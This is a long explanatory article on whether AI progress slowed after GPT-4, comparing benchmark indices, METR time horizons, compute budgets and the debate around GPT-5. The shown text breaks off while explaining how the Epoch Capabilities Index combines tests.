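# Is AI capability progress slowing? The evidence from GPT-4 and its successors

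## The models after GPT-4 and the dispute about them

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023. TechPowerUp's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Claims to Outperform Humans in Certain Academic Benchmarks* (2023) reproduces the company's announcement that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. For some time no later model seemed to repeat that jump, and researchers, investors and journalists have argued since about whether AI progress is slowing.

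Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks a stall in AI progress is unlikely but warns that it could cause a financial crash, because the people putting trillions into AI expect advances to continue at about the present pace. Some American policy rested on a similar expectation. Booth (2024) pointed out in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?* that the 2023 reporting rules and the limits on chip exports to China were both based on the assumption that models would keep getting bigger.

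### How companies make and test a model

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training. The model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The result is called a base model. To measure how well it predicts, researchers run it on text it has never seen, take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the results. This average is called the log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score about 0.69. Perfect prediction would score zero, but real text is too unpredictable for any model to reach that.

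Post-training is everything that developers do to a base model after its initial training. In its simplest form, they show the model examples of good answers so that it answers a question, where a base model might just continue the text. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that post-training probably took under 5% of all training compute, the field's word for computation, for the chat models of 2024.

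That changed with reasoning models. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes how they are trained. The developers give the model a hard problem, and the model writes out a long chain of working. A program grades the final answer, and training then strengthens the kind of working that led to right answers and weakens the rest. This method, reinforcement learning, needs problems with answers that a machine can check, which is why the early gains came mostly in mathematics, coding and science. OpenAI released the first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. How much compute companies should put into this phase was very uncertain. For GPT-5, the AI Futures Project thought the best share was between 20% and 90%.

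Running a finished model also takes computation, called inference compute. A reasoning model uses more of it than an ordinary chat model because it writes far more tokens before it answers. A developer can use even more by running the same question a thousand times and keeping the most common answer, which raises both the score and the cost of answering each question. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's output, a method called distillation, to get most of the large model's ability at a fraction of the running cost. Most of OpenAI's "mini" models are made this way.

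People compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score too high for the test to separate them. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, OpenAI's o3 reached 93%, and on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, its o4-mini reached 99%. Epoch AI notes that by then most of the tests on which GPT-3 could achieve a meaningful score were saturated. Harder tests saturate too. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from its Intelligence Index as saturated on 4 September 2026.

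Once a test is saturated, scores flatten even if models keep improving, which looks the same as a slowdown. The usual remedy is to merge many tests into one scale. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines more than 50 benchmarks and can compare models that were never tested on the same ones. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes the scale by assigning a score of 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5.

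### The models and their dates

The table lists the models central to the dispute. The ECI scores are Epoch AI's as of 1 September 2026, and the November 2026 dates come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic made the Claude models, Google made the Gemini models, and OpenAI made the rest.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model? | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | No | No public score |
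| GPT-3.5 | November 2022, in the first ChatGPT | No | 113.0 (June 2023 version) |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | No | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | No | 128.8 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Yes | 135.8 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | No | 137.6 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 (announced 20 December 2024) | Yes | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Yes | 158.7 |
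| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Yes | 162.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Yes | Later than these data |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | Yes | Later than these data |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Yes | Later than these data |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | Yes | Later than these data |

Each of the early steps brought a new kind of ability. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recalls that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, that GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and that GPT-4 could make good use of written-out reasoning. Most of the public met GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 less than four months later, so they saw in one winter what had taken OpenAI nearly three years. Anyone who took that pace as normal was going to be disappointed. According to Epoch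 AI, many people expected a "GPT-5" as early as November 2023.

The version numbers make things worse, because companies choose them at least as much for marketing as for engineering reasons. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, told Booth that GPT-4 used about 100 times the training compute of GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was short of time and put its effort into post-training a smaller model. A few months before the release, the AI Futures Project, a well-informed outsider, wrongly thought the most likely candidate for GPT-5 was GPT-4.5, or a base model of about that size, with reasoning training added.

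Comparing scores in order of release is misleading for GPT-4.5, which came out ten weeks after o1 and scored five points lower because it had no reasoning training. It was a larger base model, and the fair comparison is with GPT-4o, which it beat by nearly nine points.

OpenAI used the name o3 for two different systems. The one it announced in December 2024 got remarkable results on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, using about 100 times the inference compute of the one it released in April 2025. The organisation behind ARC-AGI confirmed that the two were different models. The AI Futures Project suspects that they also had different base models, but this is a guess.

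Both sides of the argument cite GPT-4's record lead on the ECI, which lasted 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The next-longest lead, by o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders after GPT-4 up to June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The turnover has continued since then. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 moved past Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026.

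The short leads are weak evidence of fast progress, because the length of a lead depends on how far apart the competitors are and how often they release models. If five companies at the same level each release a slightly better model every few months, leads will be short even if the whole field is improving slowly. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two readings of the same chart, one in which GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, and one in which competition has since become much fiercer, with quicker and smaller steps. Both are probably true, but neither is much evidence of how fast the field is progressing.

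The count of leads is also imprecise, because Epoch AI treats any increase in the central estimate as a change of leader, however small. GPT-4 lost first place by about 0.3 points, although the 90% interval around its score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. Periodic refits of the index also change the scores. In the version used to count leads, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still led Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but in the September data Claude Fable 5 was ahead. The broad contrast still holds, since nobody released a clearly better model for most of a year after GPT-4 and there has been no comparable gap since.

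### Three rounds of argument

The dispute began in November 2024. According to Booth, The Information reported that Orion, an unreleased OpenAI model, had fallen short of expectations in internal tests, and Reuters and Bloomberg then reported diminishing returns at several leading companies.

GPT-5 set off the second round of the dispute in August 2025. According to Landymore, the complaint was that the model made only marginal gains on benchmarks and that many fans liked talking to it less than to the old one. Google's Gemini 3 restored some of the lost confidence in AI progress that November.

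By 2026 people were arguing about whether progress had accelerated. Epoch AI had reported in December 2025 that the best models at any date had been gaining about 15 ECI points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 a year before. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models from GPT-3.5 onward. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figure hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and then fell a long way within 2026. People could cite OpenAI's data as evidence of both an earlier stall and a recent acceleration.

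Much of this dispute involved claims about different things, so the Orion stories, GPT-5's critics and Epoch AI could all have been right. The Orion stories concerned a model that nobody outside OpenAI could test. The critics were judging a product, often by their impressions of it, and Epoch AI was estimating how fast capabilities were improving.

### What a claim of slowing has to specify

Anyone who says that progress is slowing should specify what they are measuring, per unit of what, over which period, and on which frontier.

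There are four common candidates for what to measure. The first is pretraining error, the log-perplexity described above. The second is test scores, on either one benchmark or an index. The third is the length of task that a model can finish. The evaluation group METR measures this with the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The fourth is useful work, which is what most people care about and is by far the hardest to observe.

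These can diverge for years. Reasoning training greatly raises what a model can do but does not lower its log-perplexity at all, as OpenAI concedes in a list of limitations reproduced by Mint's *Explained*. A company that spends two years on post-training will therefore show flat pretraining error and steeply rising test scores. OpenAI's list also notes that text has some irreducible unpredictability. Nobody knows how much, but the log-perplexity curve must flatten as models approach that floor. OpenAI expects each small gain near the floor to bring a larger leap in ability. That may be right, but it is only an expectation, and it makes the raw curve hard to use as evidence for either side.

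Whether progress is slowing can depend on whether it is measured per year or per unit of compute. A government deciding how long it has to prepare would naturally measure it per year. Engineers often measure it per unit of compute, because the scaling laws that guided the industry relate better performance to multiplying computing power, so each further step takes more compute than the last. Sevilla told Booth in 2024 that a model 100 times bigger than GPT-4 would need up to a million of the specialised chips known as GPUs, more than any known cluster then had. If spending grows fast enough, progress per year can hold steady while progress per unit of compute falls.

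Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how reasoning training, for a time, gave gains comparable to those of bigger pretraining runs at a tiny fraction of the cost. A measure of progress per dollar must also specify whether it counts the developer's spending or the user's. The December 2024 version of o3 was a very large improvement for the months of research it took, but a very poor one per dollar of use. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, is better than Fable 5.1 and is priced one fifth lower on TecAdmin's list, so the user's gain per dollar is larger than the scores alone suggest.

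Whether progress appears to be slowing can depend on the period measured. The leading ECI score rose 2.6 points in the fourteen months from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024), then 21.2 points in the fifteen months from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In the spring of 2024, there was good reason to see a plateau. That reason had weakened by the time of the November 2024 reports, because OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September, scored 6.6 points above the previous leader. The ECI was not yet available to show this, however.

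The estimated size of the acceleration depends on the start date and on how the data are divided. Epoch AI's figures of 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 after it come from data that begin in December 2021. When Epoch AI started at GPT-4 and fitted reasoning and non-reasoning models separately, it got 14 points a year for the reasoning models and 6 for the others.

The last item is the frontier. The public frontier counts only models that a company has released, while the internal frontier also includes those it is still testing or has decided not to release. OpenAI announced o3 four months before releasing it, and the company's November 2026 figures include an unreleased base model better than GPT-6.2's. The two frontiers can advance at different rates. If a company holds models back for safety testing, its public progress will look slow even when its research is advancing quickly.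 If it then starts releasing models sooner, public progress will speed up for a while without any change in the research.

An invented example shows how much turns on these choices. Suppose a company releases three models, and everyone accepts the figures.

| Model | Month of release | Training compute (Ash = 1) | Test score | Share of questions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0 | 1 | 40% | 60% |
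| Birch | 24 | 10 | 70% | 30% |
| Cedar | 36 | 1,000 | 85% | 15% |

A sceptic says progress has halved, because Birch gained 30 points over Ash and Cedar gained only 15 over Birch. An optimist replies that progress has doubled in speed, because errors halved each time, first in 24 months and then in 12. A third person sees no change, because the gain was 15 points a year in both periods. The company's finance director looks at the gain per tenfold increase in compute and sees a severe slowdown. Birch used ten times as much compute as Ash and gained 30 points, while Cedar used a hundred times as much as Birch and gained 15, or 7.5 for each tenfold increase.

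If the company also has an unreleased model, Dogwood, that scores 92.5% at month 36, and it had nothing better than Birch at month 24, then its best internal score rose 22.5 points in the last year, compared with 15 points a year before that. Even points per year now shows acceleration. The people in this example have all used correct arithmetic and honest statistics, but to answer different questions, and an investor, a regulator and a customer would each be right to care about a different one.

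The same pattern appears in real figures. Epoch AI reports that METR's time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second gain was smaller, but it also took less time, since GPT-4 arrived 33 months after GPT-3 and GPT-5 arrived 29 months after GPT-4. The horizon doubled about every six and a half months in the first period and slightly faster in the second, a difference much too small to support a claim that progress sped up or slowed down.

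## What counts as a leap, and whether GPT-5 was one

The 36-fold and 25-fold gains in time horizon look easy to compare because METR measures them in minutes, but nobody has found a unit of capability that represents the same amount of improvement in a weak model as in a strong one. Test scores are good for ranking models, since a model that beats another on most tests is very probably the better one. They are much worse at showing how much better it is, which is what we need to know to identify a leap or a slowdown.

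### Why equal gains in a score are not equal

The same gain in percentage points can mean very different reductions in errors. A model that improves from 50% to 55% on a test goes from 50 errors per hundred questions to 45, a tenth fewer, while one that improves from 90% to 95% goes from ten errors to five, half as many. Epoch AI acknowledges that its comparison of GPT generations, which uses raw percentage points, doesn't account for this.

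Counting errors is not obviously right either. The last few questions on a test may be far harder than the rest, or the answer key may be wrong, so that matching it is no useful gain. How much the last few points matter also depends on the job. A bank would not use a program that misread one cheque in twenty, but a chemist might be delighted if one in twenty of a program's suggestions worked.

Long tasks can make steady improvement look sudden. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish it about 90% of the time. Few people would notice the 0.9-point difference on a test of single steps, but on the whole task the model has gone from failing most of the time to being fairly dependable.

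Now suppose that a developer halves the error rate every six months, never going faster or slower.

| Month | Errors per step | Score on one-step tasks | Score on 100-step tasks | Length of task finished half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 92% | 0.02% | 8 steps |
| 6 | 4% | 96% | 2% | 17 steps |
| 12 | 2% | 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 18 | 1% | 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 24 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
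| 30 | 0.25% | 99.75% | 78% | 277 steps |

Every column describes the same model improving at the same rate. The last column doubles each time, but progress appears to have almost stopped in the one-step scores, and the 100-step scores look like a false start, then a leap, then the beginnings of a slowdown.

Real models are more complicated than this, because they can sometimes correct their mistakes and they make more of them on hard steps. But something similar seems to happen. In January 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better than earlier models, but had crossed "an invisible capability line" that made many harder coding problems solvable.

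Time horizons avoid the ceiling on percentage scores, but their minutes are not literal amounts of capability. METR's revised estimates, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 121 minutes for o3 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. GPT-5 gained 93 minutes on o3 in under four months, about 26 times GPT-4's entire horizon. I doubt anyone believes those four months brought 26 times as much progress as all of computing up to GPT-4.

 

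People therefore count doublings instead of minutes, which is sensible but still a convention. The ECI has a related weakness, because the size of its points depends on the curve that Epoch AI assumes between ability and score. Because no true scale is available, the safest conclusions are those that hold on several scales.

### Criteria for a leap

A leap should be an improvement larger than the trend predicts for the time that has passed. A model released two years after its predecessor would be expected to be much better even without a leap. This criterion alone is not enough to judge progress, because a field in which ability doubles every few months might never produce a leap and still change the world. Whether a model counts as a leap also depends on which trend one draws and over what dates.

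The gain should also appear on tests that the developer did not target. Peter Wildeford points out in *GPT-5* that benchmarks favour well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, and that reinforcement learning works best on the same tasks. Scores can therefore rise faster than general ability. Outsiders seldom know what a company trained for, so they often have to guess which tests it targeted. A targeted gain can still be real. If a company sets out to improve its model's coding and succeeds, programmers benefit.

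If a developer gets a higher score by letting the model work ten times as long, some of the gain comes from spending rather than from a better model, so models should be compared at equal cost when judging a leap. But this test can miss new abilities, which often appear first at a very high price. The version of o3 that OpenAI showed in December 2024 would fail an equal-cost comparison, although it was an early sign of what cheaper models would soon do. Prices are also an imperfect guide to costs, because companies set them to win customers.

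What most people mean by a leap, I suspect, is that a model opens a kind of work that was not possible before.

 

GPT-4 is the usual example. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* describes GPT-3.5 as useful for little more than proofs of concept, whereas Duolingo, Khan Academy, Stripe and Morgan Stanley built GPT-4 into their products. But the 100-step example shows how a model can cross a threshold like this through ordinary improvement. New uses also depend on the software around a model, and people can take months to discover them.

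Obsolete suggests that later thresholds will matter less, because models have already crossed the most important ones. That was a reasonable guess in August 2025, but it now looks wrong. OpenAI reports that "transformative capabilities" in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged only once its base models' log-perplexity fell below 0.8, well after GPT-5.

### Comparing the two generations

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Because benchmarks saturate, it could not use the same tests for both comparisons. It instead looked for benchmarks that AI researchers cited widely in each period, especially ones on which the earlier model had struggled. It found dramatic improvements both times.

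However, the method makes that result likely. A test on which the old model did badly leaves plenty of room for the new one to do better, and a test that AI researchers still cite at the end of the period is probably one on which models have been improving. Epoch AI said it was trying to capture "perceived progress" and called the exercise difficult and subjective. It also lacked scores for the original GPT-4 on three of the newer tests, two in mathematics and one in science, so it used later versions of GPT-4, one of them from April 2024. This probably made the gain to GPT-5 look smaller than it was.

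The time horizon is the only measure that covers all three models, though only on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR's original estimates were 9 seconds for GPT-3, 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The 36-fold and 25-fold gains come from these estimates and equal 5.2 and 4.6 doublings.

In January 2026, METR re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The estimated horizon fell by 35% for GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, which increased the gain between them from 25-fold to 61-fold. METR did not re-estimate GPT-3, because doing so would have required significant changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The rough comparison in the lower half of this table combines GPT-3's old figure with GPT-4's new one.

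| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 33.5 months | 29 months |
| Original estimates: gain | 36-fold | 25-fold |
| Doublings | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Months per doubling | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Revised estimates: gain | 23-fold (old figure for GPT-3) | 61-fold |
| Doublings | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Months per doubling | 7.4 | 4.9 |

The revised figures reverse which of the two jumps is larger, but they are too imprecise to settle the question. METR's confidence interval runs from 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5 and from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ a little in difficulty from the old ones, which alone would alter the trend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also records a further correction in March 2026, and Epoch AI now lists GPT-5 at 3 hours 23 minutes. This evidence does not support the claim that the pace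 fell after GPT-4, and it weakens the common claim that the jump to GPT-5 was the smaller of the two.

Epoch AI judged the jumps to GPT-4 and GPT-5 to be consistent with METR's long-term trend. If a leap has to exceed the trend, then GPT-4, the usual standard for a leap, was not one. It felt like one mainly because the public had first encountered GPT-3.5 only months earlier.

Wildeford's forecast provides a better test for GPT-5. He expected METR to find a horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and the actual result was a little low but well within that range. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* reports that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend". Both descriptions can be right, depending on the trend line. METR first estimated that the horizon doubles every seven months. At that pace, starting from GPT-4's original 5.4 minutes,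 it would reach only about an hour and a half by August 2025. GPT-5 beat that line but fell slightly short of Wildeford's steeper one.

The evidence from untargeted tests is thin. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, Epoch AI's *GPT-5* entry gives the model 10%, compared with 5% for OpenAI's o3-pro and 16% for xAI's Grok 4. Wildeford also gave weight to specialists with a good record of judging models. The mathematician Daniel Litt saw no noticeable improvement in mathematics, and the forecaster Jesse Richardson did not find GPT-5 good at predicting elections. These are reasons to doubt that GPT-5 was a leap over the models of early 2025, but they are little evidence of how much it improved on GPT-4.

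GPT-5 does well on cost. Obsolete puts the price of processing a million tokens at $37.50 for GPT-4 and $3.44 for GPT-5, although the saving per answer is smaller because a reasoning model generates many more tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 beat o3 while generating 50% to 80% fewer tokens. According to Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens, the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while o3 cost $8. On these figures, GPT-5's output for a typical answer would cost roughly 40% to 75% less than o3's.

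Programming is the clearest case of a new kind of work. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real faults in existing software. Obsolete gives GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, a score of 2.8% and GPT-5 65%. OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5, but it used its own setup and a subset of the tasks, so scores from different testers should be compared with care. Even so, a model that fixes most of the faults is useful in a way that one fixing about 3% of them is not. But o3 and Anthropic's models already had much of this ability before GPT-5.

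The advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and perhaps larger, but GPT-5 was not a leap over the models released just before it.

### The launch and the case against GPT-5

OpenAI announced GPT-5 as "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". At the launch, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any subject.

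GPT-5 was a system of several models, with a router that sent each question to one of them. Calcalist reports that the router malfunctioned on launch day, and that thousands of users signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Altman soon restored it for paying customers. On Polymarket, a betting site, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour.

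That last figure comes from Gary Marcus, in *GPT-5*, the fullest statement of the sceptics' case. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, argued that people had seen GPT-3 and GPT-4 as radical advances, while GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, released a month earlier, and worse on ARC-AGI-2. He conceded that it might be a moderate quantitative improvement. His main complaint was that, like its predecessors, it broke the rules of chess, got the parts of objects wrong in pictures, and invented facts.

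Marcus believes these failures have a common cause. He argues that neural networks do not generalise reliably to cases unlike their training data, and that more scaling will not fix this. He cites an Arizona State University study, which found that a model's written-out reasoning broke down on kinds of problem it had not been trained on. By "hitting a wall" he means real progress on some dimensions and none on others, which is a more careful claim than many readers took him to be making.

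A list of failures cannot show how fast models are improving, however, because even a rapidly improving model will fail at something. We also need to know how often it fails. OpenAI reports that GPT-5's answers, when it reasoned first, were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. This is the company's own measurement, but if it is even roughly right, the reduction matters a good deal, as the 100-step example shows. The number of failures could have fallen sharply even if Marcus is right that the kinds of failure had not changed.

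Academics who spoke to the journalist Ian Krietzberg for *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* were also unimpressed. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said that improvements were slowing and were less dramatic than in the first few releases. He called the coding gains low-hanging fruit and preferred to discount OpenAI's other claims until millions of people had used the model. John Licato of the University of South Florida had hoped for something like much better video processing, and said, "This is GPT-4.2." He agreed that the model would be better, and his objection was partly to the name. Neither academic offered a measurement.

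*New Scientist*'s headline described GPT-5's gains as modest and a sign of slowing progress. The article argued that on many benchmarks, GPT-5 improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, the *New Scientist* reporter named MMLU and HumanEval, both of which were close to saturation.

In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, a *New Yorker* article, the computer scientist Cal Newport made a stronger argument. He argued that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much because OpenAI pretrained larger models on more text. In his account, companies found after GPT-4 that this brought diminishing returns, so they turned to post-training, which he compared to tuning a car they had already built. He concluded that post-training could produce better products but not continued large leaps in ability.

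OpenAI's later data support part of Newport's argument. Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes that it then hardly changed up to GPT-5.2. Newport was right that the gains had come from somewhere other than pretraining, but he expected too little from the alternative. He asked whether AI might be about as good as it was going to be for a while. By late 2026, the best model's ECI score was 173, compared with GPT-5's 150. The index rose about as much in the fifteen months after GPT-5 as it had in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

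Some coverage went further than the critics. In *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We've Already Hit Peak AI*, Joe Wilkins quoted Marcus's remark that few companies found 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024, then said that the technology was not getting better at all. But GPT-5 ranked first among the 136 models that Epoch AI's index tracked at the time.

The disappointment may have affected policy too. *Obsolete* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said two days after the launch that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", and that Trump soon afterwards let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China. The timing does not prove that the disappointment led to the decision, and there were commercial reasons to allow the sales. But people in Washington were treating GPT-5 as evidence about the future of AI.

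### What the replies get right

Interconnects argues that progress had felt slow because companies released models so often, each only slightly better than the last. The ECI scores support this. GPT-5 scored 23.8 points above GPT-4, but o3 had already gained 20.9 of those points by April 2025. If OpenAI had released nothing between March 2023 and August 2025, users would have seen the whole improvement at once, and they would surely have reacted very differently.

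This is also why o3 was the natural comparison for GPT-5. GPT-5's reasoning model replaced o3 in ChatGPT, and Transformer found that the two performed about the same on several coding benchmarks. But o3 was less than four months old at the time. GPT-5's gain of 2.9 ECI points over o3 works out to a little over 9 points a year, which is below the recent trend. The revised time horizons imply a doubling time of about four and a half months, slightly slower than the 4.3 months of METR's revised trend since 2023. Neither rate means much over so short a period. Comparing the small step from o3 to GPT-5 with the 33-month step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is not a fair way to show that progress has slowed.

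The other reply is that if earlier leaps came from huge increases in computing power, GPT-5 is a poor test of whether such increases still work, because it did not have one. Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, confirmed that it lacked the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had. Partly for this reason, Transformer's writer decided that their first verdict on GPT-5, "surprisingly incremental", had been too hasty.

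### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not published the figures, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Part of the explanation is that, until reasoning models appeared, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training.

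Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers: $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Tripling pretraining would cost another $400 million, and tripling post-training another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that, with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pretraining. It also estimates that these methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance, and so spend about $22 million in total instead of $202 million. It warns that the tenfold figure is rough and varies with the benchmark.

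This explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller run, but not why it chose to. It could have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI was short of time and of compute for experiments. Post-training at scale takes a lot of trial and error, and people have to design and collect good training problems. The process is slower with a large model because the model has to attempt those problems over and over. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been waiting for a GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model would also be cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

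All of this concerns only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks the total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Even training compute is hard to define if a large model writes some of the training text for a smaller one.

Epoch AI expected the arrangement to be temporary. By one estimate, companies were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of the pretraining budget would match it in eight months, and further increases would no longer be cheap. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's log-perplexity figures began to fall again with GPT-5.3, which fits the prediction, though better methods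 can also lower log-perplexity.

A sceptic can reasonably answer the compute argument by asking why GPT-5 was not a much bigger model. Epoch AI itself thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5. If OpenAI tried a larger model, was disappointed and went back to a smaller one, the small size of GPT-5 is some evidence of weak returns from pretraining. Wildeford could not tell whether OpenAI had passed over GPT-4.5 as a base for the sake of speed or because it did not help, but he thought the second reason would count strongly against further scaling of pretraining.

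After OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some people thought that reinforcement learning might bring extremely rapid gains during 2025. Wildeford argued that if they were right, GPT-5 should have been a leap. Since it was not, he counted it as strong evidence against the idea.

### Common errors

Slowdowns are easiest to find on saturated tests. On MMLU, the figures behind the *New Scientist* article were 44% for GPT-3, 86% for GPT-4 and a few points more for GPT-5. GPT-4 had gained 42 points and left only 14, so no later model could have matched its gain. On HumanEval, the scores were 0%, 67% and 93.4%. GPT-5 gained far fewer points than GPT-4 had, but it cut the error rate to a fifth, from 33% to 6.6%, while GPT-4 had cut it to a third. Someone judging by the proportional drop in errors could argue that the second advance was larger.

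Comparing a new model with last month's best measures the competition more than the pace of progress, though it is a fair way to choose which one to buy. Marcus's comparison with Grok 4 has this problem, because a rival's recent improvement makes the next release look worse even though the field has moved forward. Optimists make the opposite mistake when they choose a weak starting point. Obsolete compares GPT-4o's 9.3% on a set of hard mathematics problems with nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro. GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, and GPT-5 Pro uses extra computation on every question, so the gap reflects both better training and much higher spending per answer.

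Version numbers don't help in deciding what counts as a leap. Timothy B. Lee (2025), in *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn’t call it that*, applied the name GPT-5 to GPT-4.5. Wildeford thought o1 deserved the name because it came closest to a real change of method, and Obsolete thought OpenAI could have used it for o3. If OpenAI had followed any of these suggestions, the supposed disappointment of August 2025 would have been a routine update with a different name. The name "GPT-5" also covered more than one level of ability. Willison (2025) quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who pointed out that GPT-5 came top of Artificial Analysis's ranking at its highest reasoning setting but below GPT-4.1 at its lowest. The router could switch a user between strong and weak models within a single conversation, so two people who had both tried "GPT-5" might have been judging very different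 models.

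## Trends in combined benchmark scores

How large an advance GPT-5 seems to be depends on which model it is compared with. A trend line fitted to all the leading models depends less on any single comparison. Most studies of the overall trend fit this line to scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so their results are only as reliable as the index's method of combining benchmarks.

### How the index joins different tests

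The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who adapted it from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has one number, its ability. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The formula that connects them is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. A computer estimates ability, difficulty and slope together, adjusting them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

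A hypothetical example shows how this can compare two models that have no test in common. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. Finch took only the easy test and scored 50%, while Osprey took only the hard one and scored 73%. Heron took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one.

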